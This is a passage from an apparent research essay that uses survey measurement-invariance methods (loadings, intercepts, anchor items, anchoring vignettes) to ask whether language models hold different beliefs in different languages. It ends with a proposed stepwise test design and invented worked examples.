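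These doubts are reasonable, but some interpretations are still better than others. Translating the Korean word for Paris as "Warsaw" is a bad interpretation whether or not a perfect one exists. In the example of the four traditions, researchers can't tell a different cut-off from a uniform change in belief. But if the model said "yes" to Shinto and "no" to Buddhism in Japanese, and the reverse in English, moving the cut-off couldn't explain the difference. Either the ranking of the two traditions would have changed, or *shūkyō* would have to depend on something other than creeds, which researchers could then try to identify.

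Smolin and Wilder's study makes such a partial comparison within one language. They estimated the model's degree of belief for each case and, separately for each form of the question, how high that degree had to be before the model would act. The forms included a bet and a choice with stated penalties for each kind of error. Weaker models often had a higher threshold for bets. Such a model would seem to hold two beliefs if it were judged by one reply to each form.

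They could separate belief from threshold because they assumed that the model's belief about a case stayed the same when the form of the question changed, much as Davidson held belief steady to find out what Kurt meant. That assumption is modest when the bet and the list of costs are in the same language, but whether belief stays the same between English and Japanese is exactly what is in dispute. Researchers therefore have to choose some questions on which they will assume that both belief and meaning stay the same, and the model's answers alone can't prove that they chose the right ones.

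## How survey research tests whether a question measures the same thing in two languages

Survey researchers must choose between the same two explanations when they compare people who answered in different languages. For example, Latinos interviewed in Spanish expressed more trust in officials, but they may have actually trusted officials more, or the questions may have measured trust differently in Spanish. Pérez (2011) separated these two kinds of difference in *The Origins and Implications of Language Effects in Multilingual Surveys* and found both among Latino respondents.

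Researchers test for *measurement invariance* to look for questions that work differently between languages. The test requires assumptions, but it makes clear which assumptions a comparison needs.

### The definition

Measurement invariance holds when people with the same attitude or ability are equally likely to give each answer, whichever language they answer in. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, write this as

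*F*(*x* | *w*, *v*) = *F*(*x* | *w*)

Here *x* stands for the answers to the items, *w* for the latent value (the attitude or ability the items are meant to measure), *v* for the group, in this case the language, and *F* for the distribution of answers. The left side describes the answers of people in one group who have the latent value *w*, and the right side describes the answers of everyone who has that value. If the two sides are equal, then once we know someone's attitude, also knowing their language doesn't help us predict their answers.

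Invariance makes the two groups' scores comparable without making them equal, as Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*. If Spanish speakers were more trusting than English speakers on average, a perfectly invariant questionnaire would show it. The paper also cites an earlier review, which found that only a very small share of comparative studies in the social sciences checked for invariance before comparing groups.

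### Intercepts and loadings

Nobody can observe *w*, so researchers need a model of how it produces answers. The usual one is a straight line:

answer = intercept + loading × latent value + error

The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose latent value is zero. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the latent value rises by one. The error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a slip or a passing mood.

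Leitgöb and colleagues use the example of attitudes to immigration, measured by asking whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. Suppose that higher numbers mean stronger agreement, and that an English speaker and a Japanese speaker both have a latent value of 2. The item about welcoming immigrants has a loading of 0.8 in both languages, but its intercept is 1.0 in English and 1.6 in Japanese. Leaving out the error, their answers are

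- English: 1.0 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6
- Japanese: 1.6 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2

The Japanese speaker seems more welcoming, although the two have the same attitude. We couldn't tell that their attitudes match from this item alone, because a Japanese speaker with a latent value of 2.75 and an intercept of 1.0 would also answer 3.2.

### From the same structure to the same intercepts

With several items, researchers can check whether one difference in attitude accounts for all the differences in the answers. The most popular method is *multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis*, which fits the straight-line model to both languages at once. It starts with a loose version of the model and adds a requirement at each step:

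| Level | What must be the same in both languages | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items measure the latent variable | nothing yet |
| Metric | also the loadings | how the latent variable relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | also the average latent value |
| Strict | also the amount of error in each item | the same as for scalar |

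The configural step would fail if, for instance, answers about supporting immigrants on arrival and answers about welcoming them were correlated in English but unrelated in Japanese. The items would then not form one scale in Japanese, and there would be no common attitude to compare.

Equal loadings are enough for studying relationships because an intercept adds the same amount to everyone's answer within a language. On the item above, people with latent values of 2 and 3 would answer 2.6 and 3.4 in English, and 3.2 and 4.0 in Japanese. The gap is 0.8 in both languages, so researchers can compare how steeply attitudes fall with age in each. They can't yet say which language group is more welcoming, because that depends on the intercepts.

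Most researchers ignore the strict level because unequal error doesn't bias a comparison of averages. But unequal error still violates the definition, because if Japanese answers scattered more widely around the same average, the two distributions would differ.

### Judging the fit

Each added requirement makes the model fit the data a little worse, even if only by chance. Researchers therefore have to decide how much worse a fit they will accept.

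An older test uses the *chi-square* statistic, which measures the gap between the model and the data. It checks whether requiring equal values across languages increases the statistic by more than chance would explain. But chi-square also grows with the number of respondents. Suppose requiring equal intercepts for three items in two languages adds 4 to chi-square with 200 respondents. The usual cut-off is about 6, so the items pass. With 2,000 respondents, the same small misfit would add about 40, and the items would fail.

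A more common rule uses the *comparative fit index* (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which the items are unrelated. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, researchers usually accept the next level if the CFI falls by no more than about 0.01. For example, a fall from 0.975 to 0.968 would pass, but a fall to 0.940 wouldn't. This threshold is a rule of thumb based on simulations, so a result close to it is weak evidence either way.

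### When one item works differently

Survey data seldom meet all the requirements, often because of particular items. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people with the same latent value answer it differently in the two languages.

DIF is *uniform* if the gap is the same at every latent value, as it was when only the intercepts differed. It is *nonuniform* if the loadings differ. Suppose the intercept is 1.0 in both languages but the loadings are 0.8 and 0.5. Two people answering in different languages would give the same answer if they both had a latent value of zero, but their answers would differ by 0.6 if they both had a latent value of 2.

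Researchers can find the item responsible by dropping the requirements one at a time. Cheung (2025), in *Measurement Invariance*, describes how the *modification index* helps with this by estimating how far chi-square would fall if the model no longer required a particular loading to be equal in both groups. A large value points to the item that fits worst.

If the remaining items still work the same way in both languages, the questionnaire has *partial invariance*. The usual definition requires only two items with equal loadings and intercepts, but it is less certain whether two are enough for a trustworthy comparison. Leitgöb and colleagues mention a few studies that found partial invariance insufficient, but also a detailed 2019 simulation in which it worked well under various conditions.

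In the immigration example, suppose the other two items have a loading of 0.8 and an intercept of 1.0 in both languages. Respondents with a latent value of 2 would average 2.6 across the three items in English and 2.8 in Japanese. Someone comparing those averages would conclude that the Japanese speakers' attitudes were 0.25 more favourable (0.2 divided by the loading). A model with a separate Japanese intercept for the first item would correctly estimate no difference.

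### A shift that the test can't see

Now suppose that all three intercepts are 0.6 higher in Japanese. This could easily happen if the Japanese label for "agree" is milder than the English one, because people will then choose it more readily whatever the item is about.

Every Japanese answer would then be 0.6 higher than the English answer of someone with the same attitude. But every answer would also be 0.6 higher if the intercepts were equal and the Japanese speakers' attitudes were 0.75 more favourable, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The two explanations fit the data equally well, so the model with equal intercepts passes the test even when the intercepts differ in this way, and researchers using it would infer a difference in attitude that doesn't exist.

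More respondents wouldn't help, and neither would more items if they all shifted in the same way, just as asking about more religious traditions didn't help in the earlier example.

The test gives the wrong result here because the shifts are proportional to the loadings. If the third item had a loading of 0.4, a difference of 0.75 in attitude would raise its answers by only 0.3, so a shift of 0.6 would be noticeably larger than expected. But the test would still wrongly show a difference in attitude, and would attribute the extra 0.3 to the third item.

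Comparing loadings can miss differences in a similar way. If people use the ends of the scale more in one language on every item, all the loadings rise together, which looks the same as if their attitudes were more spread out.

### Anchor items

Another way to write the model shows what is missing. In the *multiple indicators multiple causes* (MIMIC) approach, which Pérez used for Latino surveys, language can affect an answer through the attitude or directly. The average difference between Japanese and English answers to item *i* is then

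difference<sub>*i*</sub> = loading<sub>*i*</sub> × *γ* + *β<sub>i</sub>*

where *γ* is the difference in average attitude and *β<sub>i</sub>* is the item's uniform DIF. Three items give three differences, but there are four unknowns, namely *γ* and the three values of *β*. A fourth item would add one more difference and one more unknown.

Researchers therefore have to assume that *β* is zero for at least one item, called an *anchor item*. The choice can decide the result. Suppose all three loadings are 0.8, and the Japanese answers are 0.6 higher on the first two items and the same on the third. Both of these accounts fit perfectly:

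| Anchor | Difference in attitude | DIF, item 1 | DIF, item 2 | DIF, item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 or item 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Item 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The *alignment method*, which Leitgöb and colleagues recommend for comparing many groups, looks for a solution in which most items work alike across groups and only a few don't. By similar reasoning, the third item is the faulty one because it differs from the other two. This reasoning is sensible if DIF comes from scattered translation mistakes, but it would be misleading if the first two items shared a word that means something different in Japanese and only the third avoided it.

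Researchers can also choose an anchor without noticing. A latent variable has no natural unit, so they often set its scale by fixing one item's loading at 1 in both languages, which assumes that the item's true loading is the same in both. In a simulation where that item was the one that differed, the test for equal loadings usually failed to detect the difference.

A good anchor needs some support from outside the questionnaire. A question about a fact, such as whether someone has signed a petition, is less likely to differ in meaning between languages than one about whether immigrants are "welcome", but it may be a poorer measure of the attitude being studied.

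### Anchoring vignettes

Gary King and colleagues proposed a different kind of anchor in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents claimed more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China didn't.

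The respondents also used the same scale to rate several fictional people described in short *anchoring vignettes*. One was about somebody without clean drinking water who can't vote and feels that no one in the government cares. Since everyone reads about the same person, differences in the ratings should come from how respondents use the scale. The Chinese respondents tended to give the fictional people higher ratings too. After King and colleagues corrected for this, the Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

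If every Japanese answer is 0.6 higher, a vignette could show why. Respondents in both languages would read the same description of a person's views on immigration and rate how welcoming that person is. If English speakers average 2.0 and Japanese speakers 2.6, the Japanese speakers are using the scale differently, and their own attitudes are probably no more favourable. If both groups average 2.0, the difference in their own answers probably reflects a difference in attitudes.

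The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the person in the vignette. It fails if people are modest about themselves but generous to others. *Vignette equivalence* means that people in both languages understand the vignette as describing the same level of the same thing. Translation makes this hard to guarantee.

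Most English speakers and most Japanese speakers gave opposite answers to the stories about Tom and Ken, which is an example of a failure of equivalence. A higher standard for "knowing how" in Japanese would have made "yes" less common for both stories, but it wouldn't have reversed the answers, so adjusting the scale can't correct for the difference. Vignettes can therefore reveal a concept shift even when researchers can't use them to correct for it.

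### Bilingual people who answer in a language chosen at random

Researchers can also randomly assign bilingual people to answer in English or Spanish. The two groups should start with the same average attitudes and knowledge, so researchers can take the average latent value to be equal without relying on any particular item as an anchor.

In four studies with a total of 3,026 bilingual Latinos, researchers assigned people to English or Spanish forms in this way. Some participants answered part of the questions in each language, and one study had only 194 people. The researchers found DIF on most of the scales, which measured identity, political attitudes and political knowledge. Sometimes its direction varied within a scale, as on immigration opinion, where people chose the low options more easily in one language and the high options more easily in the other.

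The evidence went against poor translation, the most obvious explanation for the differential item functioning (DIF). Items whose translations people rated as worse didn't show more DIF, and DIF also appeared in questions with hardly any text. The researchers couldn't tell which other mechanism was responsible.

Random assignment makes the two groups equal before the first question, but the language could change their knowledge or attitudes during the interview. A change in political knowledge seems unlikely, since reading a question in English doesn't teach anyone a senator's name, though it might make the name easier to recall. A change in American identity is quite possible, since bilingual Latinos expressed it more strongly in English in the experiments described earlier. If English temporarily makes people feel more American, assuming equal attitudes would lead researchers to mistake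 a real change for DIF.

*Exploring Language Effects in Crosscultural Survey Research* compared the answers that the same bilingual people gave in two languages, using data from a Dutch survey panel. It first tested whether the political questions worked alike in both languages, then compared the attitudes. The average attitudes did not differ significantly, but the correlation between people's latent values in the two languages was below 1.

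A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept their positions relative to one another when they switched languages. Here some people apparently moved up and others down, and the changes roughly cancelled out, so comparing averages alone would have missed them.

### Why a failed test doesn't identify the cause

According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. The invariance test doesn't show which explanation is right, and each covers several possible causes.

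Suppose a questionnaire measures religiousness by asking people how often they pray, how often they visit a place of worship and how religious they consider themselves. Suppose also that Japanese speakers give lower answers to the last item than English speakers with the same latent religiousness. The translator may have picked a word that suggests belonging to a sect when a better one was available. Japanese may have no better word, because *shūkyō* and related words cover less than *religion* does. Or Japanese respondents may avoid strong descriptions of themselves on any subject. Each of these would lower that item's intercept in Japanese.

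An answer habit is easier to identify if the questionnaire includes opposite wordings, like those used to measure keying bias. If people agree more readily in Japanese, they will score higher on items that favour immigration and lower on reverse-scored items that oppose it. A single difference in attitude can't move the two sets of scores in opposite directions when all the loadings are positive. But a mistranslated negative in one of the opposing items could have a similar effect.

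To learn more, researchers have to change the question or ask further ones. A new translation may correct a poor choice of word but, as with the Political Compass, it can't rule out a concept shift. Researchers can test for modesty by asking Japanese speakers how musical or political they are, since modesty should lower those answers too. Leitgöb and colleagues describe *web probing*, in which people in an online survey explain how they understood a question. If the Japanese respondents write that they visit shrines but don't belong to any religious group, the meaning of the word is a better explanation than modesty.

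Passing the test doesn't rule these causes out either, because a concept shift that affects every item in proportion to its loading produces the same pattern as a real difference.

### Does a comparison need full invariance?

Some political scientists think the procedure is too strict. The dispute has centred on the index of *emancipative values*, which the political scientist Christian Welzel created by combining World Values Survey questions about autonomy, equality, choice and having a voice. Researchers use the index to explain why some countries are more democratic than others.

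Such indices often fail invariance tests. In *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016), Rudnev recalls that when he and a colleague tried to test a closely related index, the items varied so much between countries that the calculation never reached a solution. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Ronald Inglehart proposed judging an index mainly by its links to other variables instead of by how well its items fit together. Replying to Rudnev, Welzel complained that researchers discard an index for lack of internal coherence even when it is strongly linked to what it should predict.

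Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that items can fail the test for arithmetic reasons, even if everyone understands them the same way. This can happen when a scale has fixed ends and two countries have very different averages.

With a yes/no question, for example, as people's attitudes become more favourable, the probability *p* of a "yes" typically rises along an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. On the standard curve, the slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 in a country where half the people say "yes" but only 0.0475 in one where 5% do. A straight-line model would therefore find a loading about five times as large in the first country, even though the question works identically in both.

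The arithmetic is right, but it is an objection to the straight line. In this example, people with the same attitude have the same probability of saying "yes" in both countries, so measurement invariance as defined above holds. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that there are factor models for ordered categories, which don't treat answers as points on an endless line. With such a model, a difference in averages wouldn't have to produce a difference in loadings. (The problem is worth remembering for language models, which often give the same answer on nearly every run.)

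The two sides also disagree about what an index is. On a *reflective* view, an underlying attitude causes the answers, so they should rise and fall together. On a *formative* view, the answers make up the index, as the prices of bread, rent and fuel make up a cost-of-living index, which is useful even if those prices don't move together. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues treat values as formative without giving sufficient theoretical grounds.

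The formative view wouldn't help much in deciding whether a model has separate beliefs. People who ask that want to know whether something behind the answers differs between the languages, but if a belief is only a summary of the answers, different answers are different beliefs by definition.

Meuleman and colleagues also object that links to other variables can't replace the test, because comparing those links already assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose three countries have the same average values, but a translation or an answer habit adds nothing to the first country's score, 0.3 to the second's and 0.6 to the third's. If the third country is the most democratic and the first the least, the index will seem to predict democracy very well. The bias would then have produced the link that seems to show the index is valid.

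*Against the Mainstream*, a further reply from Welzel's side, maintained that non-invariance is an artefact of different averages on scales with fixed ends, and offered a mathematical proof and an empirical illustration. That would explain some failures of the usual test, but it wouldn't show that any particular failure is harmless, since a real difference in meaning can also occur where averages differ.

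In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) found that the index wasn't invariant across countries or the larger cultural zones into which Welzel groups them. He also found that it mixes different kinds of values, which distorts its apparent relationship with democracy. According to the summary of his results in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), only the items about choice, on matters such as divorce and abortion, were equivalent across countries. He reached his more favourable findings with a method that requires items to be only approximately equal.

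That method, *Bayesian approximate invariance*, is a compromise between the two sides. It assumes that the loadings and intercepts differ between groups by small amounts centred on zero. Researchers typically set the variance of these differences to 0.01, so about 95% of them should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Leitgöb and colleagues say the method works best with many groups whose small differences cancel out. When a difference is large or systematic, the method pulls the estimate for the item that differs towards the average and distorts the estimates for the others. With only two languages, the differences are also much less likely to cancel out.

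How much invariance a comparison needs depends partly on how large the observed difference is. In the example where one of three items had an intercept 0.6 too high, the simple average overstated the difference in attitude by 0.25. That error could account for all of an apparent difference of 0.2, but only an eighth of a difference of 2.

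## What invariance tests show about language models, and a design that could separate the explanations

Researchers have started to test whether questions work the same way for language models in different languages, usually by having the models answer them. This is easiest with questions that have right answers. Opinion and personality questionnaires are harder to test because, even within one language, models' answers often lack the structure that people's answers have.

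### Translated mathematics and knowledge tests

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested about 100 open models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in seven. Both tests were translated from English, and all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

Because the answers are either right or wrong, Dhar and colleagues replaced the straight-line model with a *one-parameter item response model*:

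P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A model one unit more able has a 73% chance. If the same question is 1.14 units harder in Swahili, that second model's chance drops to 47%.

Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulties separately in each language, so the scales have no common zero. If every question looks harder in Swahili, the models may be worse at Swahili, or the translations may all be harder. To align the scales, they used as anchors the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. In effect, if the anchors are 0.8 units harder in Swahili and another question is 2.0 units harder, that question's own shift is 1.2 units.

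Many questions had a significant shift, which is differential item functioning (DIF), compared with English:

| | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with significant DIF, average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| Average size of the shift, in units of difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The average shift changes a model's even chance on a question by about 22 percentage points. On the knowledge test, Swahili accounts for much of the average, with DIF on 69% of the questions, compared with 21% to 27% for each of the other five languages.

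Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability lies in particular questions rather than whole languages, so test makers could retranslate or remove the worst questions. But the method partly guarantees this conclusion, because using anchors removes any shift they share before unstable questions are counted. Whatever instability remains is bound to be specific to certain questions.

Difficulty was also the most stable property they measured. A richer version of the statistical model gives each question a *discrimination*, which works like a loading and describes how sharply the question separates strong language models from weak ones. Between languages, the discriminations correlated at only about 0.10 on average. Noise alone doesn't explain this, because estimates from two random halves of the language models, tested on mathematics in the same language, correlated at about 0.6. The questions'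 loadings therefore also seem to differ between languages, which may account for some of the apparent shifts in difficulty.

### What a shift in difficulty says about belief

Most school mathematics problems call for a calculation, so a model has little room to hold different beliefs about them in Telugu. Nearly half of the problems still had DIF. DIF is therefore common even where beliefs about the world hardly matter, so finding it in a knowledge question is weak evidence that models hold different beliefs about the answer.

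The results by subject don't suggest that concept shift is the main cause either. On the knowledge test, 45.1% of questions in science, technology and mathematics had DIF, against 23.5% in the humanities. If the cause were words that apply to different things in different languages, we would expect more DIF in the humanities, since questions about history or philosophy depend more on such words. The comparison is rough, because each subject had only about 67 questions on average.

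The data also record only whether each answer was right. If a question is harder in Swahili, the models may be giving the same wrong answer, as they would if they had all learned the same false claim, or their wrong answers may be scattered like guesses. Both patterns produce the same difficulty, so researchers would need to keep the wrong answers and check how often they match.

Dhar and colleagues also didn't compare the English questions with rewordings in English. Rewording changed models' answers considerably in Kumar's study and on the Political Compass, so some of this DIF might appear between two English versions too. Their study does show that a translated test doesn't match the original question by question. When a model gets a question right in English and wrong in Swahili, the Swahili question may be harder.

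### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

On a personality test, people who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted. Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often agreed with both. They scored this tendency so that someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 4 and someone whose answers balance gets zero. A million people averaged close to zero, while the models scored between 0.6 (GPT-4) and 1.5.

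They then had the models answer a second personality test as 100 different personas. When humans take that test, the items fall into five groups based on their answers, one for each major personality trait. None of the three models' answers produced these groups.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on a longer questionnaire. It contains *forward-keyed* items, such as "I worry about things" for neuroticism, and *reverse-keyed* ones, such as "I keep my cool". Their formula for an answer is

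answer = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + error

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the trait, *b* is a bias towards high or low answers, and *k* is 1 for forward-keyed items and −1 for reverse-keyed ones. Leaving out the error, a respondent averages *θ* + *b* on the forward-keyed items and 2*m* − *θ* + *b* on the reverse-keyed ones.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a worrier with *θ* = 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the others. A respondent with an average trait (*θ* = 3) and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. The trait moves the two averages in opposite directions and the bias moves them together, so the covariance of the two averages across respondents is

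covariance = variance of *b* − variance of *θ*

A negative correlation means that respondents differ mainly in the trait, and a positive one means that they differ mainly in bias. People and models came out on opposite sides:

| | 20,993 people | 56 models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the two averages, across five traits | −0.82 to −0.69 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Share of the variation due to bias | 9% to 16% | 81% to 90% |

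Five models gave the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed between 0.55 and 0.74 without them. The bias was only slightly weaker in larger open models. It was weaker in the ten proprietary models, but still stronger than in people overall.

Meyer and colleagues compared models but not languages. A model could also have more of this bias in Japanese than in English, and on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items, that would look like a difference in personality.

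### Attitudes that hang together too well

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, started from a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees with 68 items about their work. They gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, education and type of job, and had the models answer in their place. To see whether the same items went together, they compared the loadings in the human answers (*x<sub>i</sub>*) with those in the models' answers (*y<sub>i</sub>*), using *Tucker's φ*:

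*φ* = Σ *x<sub>i</sub>y<sub>i</sub>* / √(Σ *x<sub>i</sub>*² × Σ *y<sub>i</sub>*²)

Identical patterns have a *φ* of 1, but unrelated patterns can score nearly as high. For example, if the human loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and the model's are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, *φ* is 0.98. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore shuffled the items at random to estimate the score expected by chance.

The models reproduced the structure of the items about work performance well, with an average *φ* of 0.83 against 0.37 by chance. On attitudes to change at work, they averaged 0.77, but chance gave 0.73, and only 16 of the 37 models did significantly better than chance.

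The models also distinguished less between related attitudes. Two thirds of the pairs of subscales were too strongly correlated in the models' answers to count as measuring separate things, compared with a third in the employees' answers. One possible reason is that a model reads a profile as "hardworking" and then answers every item to match.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also gave the models some of the profiles with an English questionnaire. The average answer to an item changed by 0.26 points, compared with 0.05 between two runs in the same language. So language affected the answers, but we can't say whether it changed the attitudes the models expressed or the way the items measured them. An invariance check might have helped with a related question, whether the items worked alike for people and models, but the researchers left theirs out because the calculations didn't converge reliably.

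A model's average survey answers can look convincing even when the correlations between its answers are wrong. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested four small models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. The study calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once across people and once across runs of a model, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were. The distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between the populations of two countries, and about 1.1 to 2.1 between models and people.

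With one way of prompting, a Mistral model's average answers were as close to those of Americans as another Western country's would be. Yet its distance on this measure was 1.62, because its answers depended on one another much more rigidly than people's do. (Each run was a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers, which may have made them more alike.)

If the items don't form the same scale in two languages, an invariance test fails at its first level. Models may still have attitudes. Their answers may have a structure that human questionnaires weren't designed to measure, which is why Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) want researchers to develop new tests for models.

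### Who should count as a respondent?

Invariance tests are hard to use for studying one model's beliefs, mainly because they need many respondents who differ in whatever the items measure. Researchers have used other models, personas or repeated runs as respondents. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues note that the field hasn't agreed on which to use, and each choice changes what the result is about.

When the respondents are different models, the test measures how models differ from one another. These models are not very independent, because many of the roughly 4,500 on one public leaderboard derive from a few originals. More importantly, a structure found across models need not exist within any one of them.

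Suppose three models average 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 for trust in doctors, and each has the same average for trust in scientists. Across the models, the two averages are perfectly correlated. But each model might express less trust in scientists on the runs where it expresses more trust in doctors. "Trust in experts" would then describe the differences between models well, but not how any one model's answers vary from run to run.

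*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that the main dimension on which models' questionnaire answers differed correlated at 0.91 with a measure of giving socially desirable answers. Because this result describes differences between models, it provides little evidence about whether one model's English and Japanese answers differ on that dimension.

The ranking of models can also stay the same while all their scores change. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept broadly the same ranking on cultural values when the language, topic, role or temperature changed, even where the scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would miss an effect of language that shifted every model's score equally.

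Personas provide the variation that a single model lacks. Sühr and colleagues found that without personas or a preset first answer, a model's answers varied too little for a factor analysis, even at higher temperatures. But a test with personas measures how the model portrays people. If the model passes in English and Japanese, we learn that it portrays them consistently, but not what it would assert without a role.

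With repeated runs, the variation does come from one model, but much of it may be chance. The runs also provide less information than their number suggests. Didenko and colleagues cite a formula from survey sampling for how much less:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* measures how alike the answers to the same question are. If a model answers 20 questions 50 times each and *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is about 40, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 25 independent ones. So once each answer is reasonably well estimated, adding new questions and wordings is more useful than running the same ones again.

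Another possibility is to treat the *cases* as respondents, in the spirit of Smolin and Wilder's study of degrees of belief. For the Shinto question, researchers could ask the model about each of 200 traditions in several ways, such as a yes/no question, a rating and a bet. Each tradition would serve as a respondent, and each way of asking as an item. The latent value would be how strongly the model regards that tradition as a religion, and the groups to compare would be English and Japanese.

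The structure would then describe a single model, and the traditions would differ enough to provide real variation. But the result would hold only for that model and those traditions, and researchers would still need anchors.

### A combined design

The following design combines steps from the research on models, surveys and philosophy described so far. Nobody seems to have run them all together.

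Researchers start by asking a question many times in each language, always in a fresh conversation. They also ask it in a second English wording. If the gap between English and Japanese is no larger than the gap between two English wordings, there is little reason to look for an effect of language. If it is larger, they make these changes one after another and measure the gap each time:

1. Use new translations by people who work independently of one another. Some should translate from English into Japanese, and others should start from a question first written in Japanese.
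2. Ask each question in two opposite wordings, with the answer options in both orders, and average the results.
3. Let the model answer in full sentences and judge what the whole sentence asserts, not just its first word.
4. Subtract any gap that also appears on anchor items. Researchers should choose the anchors beforehand, for reasons that don't depend on how the model answers them.
5. State the same audience in both languages, for instance by having the user mention living in Osaka. A second version with a user in Toronto shows whether the audience matters at all.
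6. Add the English names of people and places in brackets. The disputed word itself should stay as it is, because adding "religion" after *shūkyō* would invite the model to apply the English concept.
7. Replace the disputed word with a description in both languages, as in Chalmers's test.

If only one explanation were true, this is what should happen to the gap at each step:

| Step | Separate beliefs | Failed retrieval | Concept shift | Adaptation to the speaker | Habit or translation |
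|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New translations | stays | stays | stays | stays | closes if the old translation was faulty |
| 2. Both wordings | stays | stays | stays | stays | closes if the model leans towards one answer |
| 3. Full sentences | stays | stays | stays | stays | closes if "yes" or "no" was misleading |
| 4. Anchor items | stays | stays | stays | stays | closes if the habit affects all items equally |
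| 5. Stated audience | stays | stays | stays | closes | stays |
| 6. English names | stays, unless the belief is tied to a name | shrinks | stays | stays | stays |
| 7. Description | stays | stays | closes | stays | stays |

The predictions for the anchor items depend on choosing good anchors. A question about an obscure person would be a bad anchor, because a failure to retrieve the person's name would affect the anchor too.

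A real gap will often shrink at several steps, and the order of the steps can then affect how much of the reduction is attributed to each. If stating the audience and adding a description would each remove the same part of the gap, that reduction is attributed to whichever change comes first. Researchers can check for this by testing all eight combinations of the last three steps, with each step either included or left out.

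The separate-belief view predicts that almost nothing will close the gap, so it is the explanation left over when the others fail. That is weak support, because the researchers may have missed something. The view also needs positive evidence, such as a confident answer that stays the same when the question is reworded and that the model also uses in drawing further conclusions.

### One question of fact and one of opinion

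Suppose researchers ask two models, A and B, in English and Korean whether Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. They also ask a third model, C, in English and Japanese how far it agrees, from 0 to 10, that religion is good for society. The table gives invented gaps between the languages, in percentage points for Curie and in points on the scale for religion:

| After this step | Curie, model A | Curie, model B | Religion, model C |
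|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 38 | 88 | 3.0 |
| 1. New translations | 37 | 88 | 2.9 |
| 2. Both wordings | 31 | 86 | 2.2 |
| 3. Full sentences | 28 | 85 | 2.2 |
| 4. Anchor items | 28 | 85 | 1.8 |
| 5. Stated audience | 28 | 85 | 1.5 |
| 6. English names | 5 | 84 | 1.5 |
| 7. Description | 5 | 84 | 0.3 |
| For comparison: two English wordings | 4 | 4 | 0.3 |

Model A places Curie's birth in Warsaw in 98% of English runs but only 60% of Korean ones. Part of that gap comes from a tendency to answer "no" in Korean. With the new translations, the model says "yes" 61% of the time when asked in Korean whether she was born in Warsaw, and "no" 73% of the time when asked whether she was born somewhere else. The average is 67%, which reduces the gap to 31 points. Reading full sentences raises the Korean figure to 70%.

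The anchors are facts about very famous people, and the model gets them right equally often in both languages, so there is no baseline difference to subtract. Stating the audience changes nothing. Adding "Marie Curie" in Latin letters then raises the Korean figure to 93%. The remaining gap of 5 points is about as large as the gap between two English wordings. The question contains no disputed word, so replacing "was born" with a description makes no difference. Failed retrieval is the best explanation for most of the original gap.

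Model B answers Warsaw on only 10% of Korean runs, and none of the steps raises that rate much. When asked an open question in Korean, it answers Paris on 80% of runs, even with her English name in brackets. It also answers in Korean that she grew up in France and didn't have to move abroad to study there. These answers are far more consistent than guesses would be, and they are what we would expect if the model had a separate belief in Korean.

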